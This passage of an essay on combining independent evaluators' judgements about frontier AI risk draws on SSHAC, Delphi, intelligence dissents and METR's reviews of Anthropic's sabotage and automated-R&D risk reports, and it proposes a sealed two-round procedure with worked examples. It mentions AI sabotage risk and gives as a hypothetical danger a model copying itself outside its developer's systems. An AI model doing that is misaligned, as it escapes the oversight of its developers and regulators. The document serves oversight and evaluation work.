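Participants have defined roles. A *proponent* argues for one model, a *resource expert* supplies data, and an *evaluator expert* must represent the full range of technically defensible views, including ones they don't hold. One person can take more than one role but must make clear which one they are acting in. At the highest level, several evaluator experts each make an assessment, and a facilitator combines them.

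Nobody can use outcomes to check whether SSHAC makes hazard estimates more accurate. Engineers often need estimates of shaking so strong that it should occur at a site only once in 10,000 years, and a few decades of records can't test them. The main argument for SSHAC is that other people can follow how the experts reached their answer. AI evaluators can't check their estimates of catastrophic risks against outcomes either, but they rarely have the years that a full SSHAC study can take.

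### Recorded dissent

National Intelligence Estimates give the joint view of US intelligence agencies, and an agency that disagrees can record its dissent. The October 2002 estimate concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Part of the evidence was that Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium.

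The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the conclusion. The Department of Energy accepted it but thought the tubes were probably for something else. The Department of Energy had the government's leading centrifuge experts, so its view of the tubes deserved far more weight than one vote among several. A count of agencies on the main question would have put the department in the majority.

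The public version released that month mentioned that some specialists disagreed about the tubes but didn't name their agencies, and it omitted the State Department's broader dissent. After the invasion, American inspectors found no revived nuclear programme and concluded that the tubes were most likely for rockets.

Senior officials could read the dissents in the classified version, but the war still went ahead. Recording dissent lets decision-makers notice a good objection but doesn't make them act on it. For AI evaluators, the most useful record would name the piece of evidence the dissenter rejects and describe the dissenter's experience with that kind of evidence.

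### When to reveal a colleague's forecast

In Delphi and IDEA, the organiser normally shows all the experts the first estimates. In *Designing Silence*, Lukyanov (2026) asks whether the organiser should do this when experts care about their reputations.

Two experts, A and B, make yes-or-no forecasts about a claim that is equally likely to be true or false. Each locks in a first forecast, receives new evidence, and makes a final forecast. B may learn A's first forecast before making a final one. A client then sees all the forecasts and makes a decision, after which the truth is revealed and each expert gains a reputation for high or low ability. In the main example, 40% of experts have high ability. For these experts, the first evidence is right 82.5% of the time and the second 95%. For the others, the figures are 55% and 62.5%.

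Low-ability experts whose new evidence contradicts their first forecast sometimes repeat it anyway, because consistency makes them look competent. They are more likely to do this if they hear that a colleague agreed with them. The best rule in this example is never to reveal a disagreement and to reveal agreements at random, about 71% of the time. Disagreements then make up 45% of all cases but 74% of those in which B hears nothing. Hearing nothing therefore makes B's first forecast more likely to be wrong, so B takes the new evidence seriously. If the organiser revealed every agreement, B could always tell from silence that the colleague had disagreed.

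The benefit is small. The client decides correctly 79.2% of the time, compared with 78.9% if B always sees A's forecast, a gain of about three decisions per thousand. The gain over showing B nothing is more than ten per thousand. With two colleagues, the organiser doesn't need a lottery and can tell B if both agreed with B, and otherwise say nothing.

These results assume that both kinds of error are equally bad. If missing a danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, showing B nothing is better than either the selective rule or full disclosure. In this case, the client takes precautions unless both experts say "safe" twice. An expert who has heard a colleague agree on "safe" is more likely to repeat it despite alarming new evidence, so the client misses more dangers. Lukyanov doesn't work out the best possible rule for such a client.

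The prospect of feedback might also tempt B to misreport its first forecast, because that forecast determines what counts as agreement and so what B will hear later. Lukyanov shows that under certain conditions B still does best to report honestly, partly because an expert whose final forecast is wrong looks better if the first one was right. The result doesn't cover effort, because the experts in the model receive their evidence automatically. Real evaluators can choose how hard to work, and one who expects to see four other reports before the final deadline may put less effort into its own first tests.

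The model also has an outcome in which everyone forecasts at random and readers learn nothing, whatever the organiser reveals. Lukyanov's comparisons apply only when experts start out giving informative forecasts, the truth comes out, and the experts' evidence is independent. The last two conditions are not safe to assume for capability thresholds.

Even if experts cared only about the accuracy of their own final forecast, the client would do better with no feedback than with the selective rule or full disclosure. B would sensibly stick to a forecast that A had confirmed, so the client, who already knows A's view, would lose the chance to learn B's new evidence. This is another reason for evaluators to report the likelihood ratio from their own tests separately from their overall judgement.

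### METR's two versions of one review

An evaluator can keep an earlier judgement visible after a developer responds by publishing a separate review of each version of the developer's report. METR did this in March 2026 for the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, readers saw only the final versions of the report and METR's review, although METR explained in the review that both had gone through several revisions before publication.

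It did the same in May with METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating scientific research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months given modest improvements to its tools. Five at first gave answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

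METR's original review rated Anthropic's inaccurate description of the survey a significant issue. Anthropic was expected to correct it, so the updated review drops the complaint and finds no problem with how Anthropic presented the evidence. Someone who read only the update could think the description had been accurate from the start. METR published both versions, with an appendix listing the differences, and recommends the original.

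Both versions kept METR's main criticism, which was that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. The most reassuring answer in the survey, for example, was a probability below 50%, which could mean 1% or 49%. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence, including its own tests and months without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

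The "original" was still not a sealed judgement, because METR finished both versions on 27 April, after sending Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it requested no redactions. Readers can therefore see what METR removed because of expected corrections, but not what it thought before Anthropic responded. Publishing a hash of the review before 25 March would have let readers see that too.

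A review like this also depends on someone asking for it. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

### A candidate procedure for AI evaluators

The procedure below is a construction from these parts. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

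1. **Announced start.** Before testing begins, a coordinator who will not judge the model publishes its name, the definition of the threshold, the number of evaluators, the deadlines and what everyone has agreed to publish.
2. **Sealed first judgements.** Each evaluator gives its starting probability, the likelihood ratio from its own tests with a range, its overall probability, and the outside evidence it used. It publishes a hash of this document. The coordinator opens the documents only when all have arrived.
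3. **Exchange of evidence.** The evaluators see each other's methods and results, question each other and repeat doubtful tests. They don't yet see each other's probabilities.
4. **Second judgements.** Each evaluator, working alone again, revises the likelihood ratio for its own tests if necessary and gives a probability based on everyone's evidence. It explains every change and any disagreement.
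5. **Publication of both rounds.** The coordinator publishes both sets of judgements, along with each evaluator's access, ties and material redactions. Hazardous details go only to people who need them.

Unlike Delphi and IDEA, this procedure hides the probabilities during the exchange. Lukyanov's model gives some reason to do this, because in it a colleague's confirmation can make an expert ignore new evidence. Evaluators can often guess each other's views from the results, but they have to look at the results to do so.

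Publishing both rounds could make evaluators reluctant to change their minds, since everyone will see the change. Requiring a reason for each change should help, because a reason such as "We found that our software had cut the model off after ten minutes" is not very embarrassing. Readers would probably think better of an evaluator who wrote that than of one who ignored the fault.

Disclosing evaluators' ties may give them less reason to resist those ties. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) models a panel whose members file sealed, named reports and each have a tie that favours one answer. If readers know about an evaluator's tie to a developer, they partly blame the tie when the evaluator's reassuring report turns out to be wrong, so the mistake does less damage to the evaluator's reputation for ability.

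Lukyanov and Salakhov propose that, after the reports are locked, an auditor publish only how many experts have ties that lean each way. In their model, for any given set of reports, readers learn as much about the danger from this count as they would from a list naming each expert's tie, but the experts' incentives differ. In a large panel where nearly everyone follows their tie, the reputational reward for following contrary evidence is four times as large when ties are hidden as when they are named, and five times as large when only the count is published.

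Evaluators should name ties that are already public, such as Accenture's business with Anthropic, because giving only a count wouldn't hide them. A count might be worth trying for less visible ties, such as a pending job offer. Evaluators can keep the line on redactions as short as the one at the top of METR's Frontier Risk Report, provided they also state there who decided what was material.

### The five evaluators go through it

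Suppose our five evaluators use this procedure on one model. As before, all start from 50%, and each test has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 if it raises an alarm and 3/7 if it doesn't. Three tests raise an alarm.

During the exchange, evaluators 1 and 2 discover that they used the same set of questions, so their two alarms are one piece of evidence. Evaluator 4 learns that its agent software had stopped the model from using a tool it needed. The evaluator repeats the test with working software and this time gets an alarm.

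| Evaluator | First judgement | What the exchange revealed | Evidence after the exchange | Second judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | Same questions as evaluator 2 | 7/3, shared with 2 | 84% |
| 2 | 70% | Same questions as evaluator 1 | Already counted | 84% |
| 3 | 70% | No problem | 7/3 | 84% |
| 4 | 30% | Faulty software; repeat raised an alarm | 7/3 | 84% |
| 5 | 30% | No problem | 3/7 | 70% |

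The first four evaluators ignore the faulty run and multiply 7/3 × 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7, which gives odds of 49:9, or 84%. Evaluator 5 thinks its colleague adjusted the new software too much during the repeat, so it gives that test no weight. This leaves odds of 7:3, or 70%.

The second judgements all rest on the same evidence, so a regulator should average them, which gives 82%, rather than multiply their odds, which would give 99.95%.

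The first judgements show how much the exchange mattered. Counting the shared questions once but accepting evaluator 4's original result would give exactly 50%. The regulator can see that the answer is 50%, 70% or 84% depending on how it treats one test, and can pay someone to run that test again. If the evaluators had published only their second judgements, the four matching figures of 84% would have looked much more reliable than they are.

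If evaluators in an open round look for faults only in results that disagree with the majority, they will drift towards the majority even when it is mistaken. They should check alarming results as carefully as reassuring ones, and choose which tests to repeat before they know which results are in the minority.

### Two weeks before release

Evaluators who get 14 days' notice could spend eight days testing, one writing their first judgements, three exchanging evidence and repeating tests, one writing their second judgements and one making redactions. They would have time for only a few questions, such as a best guess, a range and a confidence level for each of three thresholds, and not for the 50 sets of estimates in the ransomware study.

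The exchange takes time away from testing. If that lowered each evaluator's accuracy from 70% to 68%, a majority of five independent evaluators would be right 81% of the time instead of 84%. Finding one faulty test could easily make up for this, but an exchange that found nothing would make the majority slightly less accurate.

When even 14 days aren't available, the evaluators could publish their first judgements at release and those from the second round a month later. The regulator would at least have independent judgements in time, and the later round could still lead to new safeguards. An evaluator that finds an immediate danger, such as a model that has copied itself outside the developer's systems, should tell the developer and the government at once, since sealing only keeps its conclusion from other evaluators.

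### When few people are qualified

For some dangers, only two evaluators may have the necessary expertise. Their answers then can't be anonymous, because each can work out the other's from the average. If the danger is biological, for example, adding three organisations that know little biology would bring the number of signatures to five but add little knowledge.

SSHAC's roles offer a partial solution. The two specialists can act as proponents for their own tests, while people who know statistics or elicitation question them. Everyone then gives second judgements only on the parts they understand. The specialists may still share a blind spot that no outsider would notice, and evaluators should report that the biological judgement rests on two teams.

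Panels of AI models could be faster and cheaper than panels of experts. *Scalable Delphi* explores this idea. It also cites earlier work in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and had a positive bias. In Kohli's test, nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones, so AI models shouldn't replace missing experts, though they could help find gaps in the experts' reasoning.

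### One evaluator with decisive evidence

In the earlier example of a break-in test, one success outweighs four failures. Suppose only evaluator 3 gets the model to break in. Its first judgement is 98%, and the other four evaluators each report 38%.

The median is 38%. A version of Delphi that sent back only that number would put pressure on evaluator 3 to lower its estimate, even though it has the best evidence. In the candidate procedure, the other evaluators examine the record of the break-in. If they accept it, they should all move to 84%. If the break-in turns out to have been caused by a configuration error, evaluator 3 should lower its estimate instead.

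If the record is too sensitive for the other evaluators to see, a reviewer with clearance could check it and publish a likelihood ratio for them to use. Without such a reviewer, the second judgements would stay far apart, and the regulator should ask to see the evidence before averaging the judgements.

### Collusion before sealing

Evaluators could agree on their answers before committing to them, even without a conspiracy. In a small field, two colleagues might discuss a surprising result over lunch, and a hash of each report would prove only that neither colleague changed their report after committing to it.

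The coordinator announces the number of evaluators at the start, so that readers can notice a missing report, but publishes their names only once the first judgements are sealed, which makes it harder for evaluators to find out whom to contact. Each evaluator should also declare any contact it had with others about the model. However, the developer knows all the names and could pass messages between evaluators or tell one what another has found.

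The coordinator can look for signs of collusion over time. Five independent evaluators like those in our example would be unanimous about 17% of the time, and the chance that they would be unanimous on at least eight models out of ten is less than 1 in 40,000. Such a record would call for an investigation, though the cause might be a shared test rather than collusion. This check would miss evaluators who colluded only on one important release. To catch them, someone would have to compare their judgements with their test records.

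### Publishing at once, or writing one report

In the 14-day schedule, immediate open publication would let the public read the first warnings, and outside experts start looking for mistakes, around day nine instead of day 14.

But if the evaluators published only their verdicts, each as they finished, the order could decide the result. Suppose evaluators 1 and 2 in the worked example finished first and both said yes. The other three would follow, and the regulator would receive five warnings based on one set of questions, which alone supports a 70% probability of danger. If evaluators 4 and 5 finished first, the same evidence would produce five reassuring verdicts. A regulator who knew about herding and counted only the first two would put the probability of danger at 16%, when the corrected evidence supports 84%.

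Publishing probabilities and evidence at once would avoid most of this. Readers could spot the shared questions, and evaluator 4 could still find its faulty software. But readers would lose the record of what each evaluator thought alone, which shows how much weight the group's agreement deserves. For a minor update to a model, that loss may matter less than a five-day delay.

A single joint report is easier for a minister to use, and stops a developer from quoting whichever of five reports it likes best. It can also protect an evaluator who fears losing access for raising an alarm. But in our example, the evaluators might jointly report the danger as "about 80%". The minister couldn't tell from this that one evaluator had rejected a crucial test, or that the figure would have been 50% before another evaluator repeated the test. Negotiating the text could also take longer than writing five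 short judgements. The group might settle on a phrase like "a serious possibility", which Kent's colleagues all accepted even though they meant quite different things by it.

The evaluators could still write a one-page joint summary for the minister. They should start it only after locking their second judgements, so that arguing over the wording can't change the numbers.
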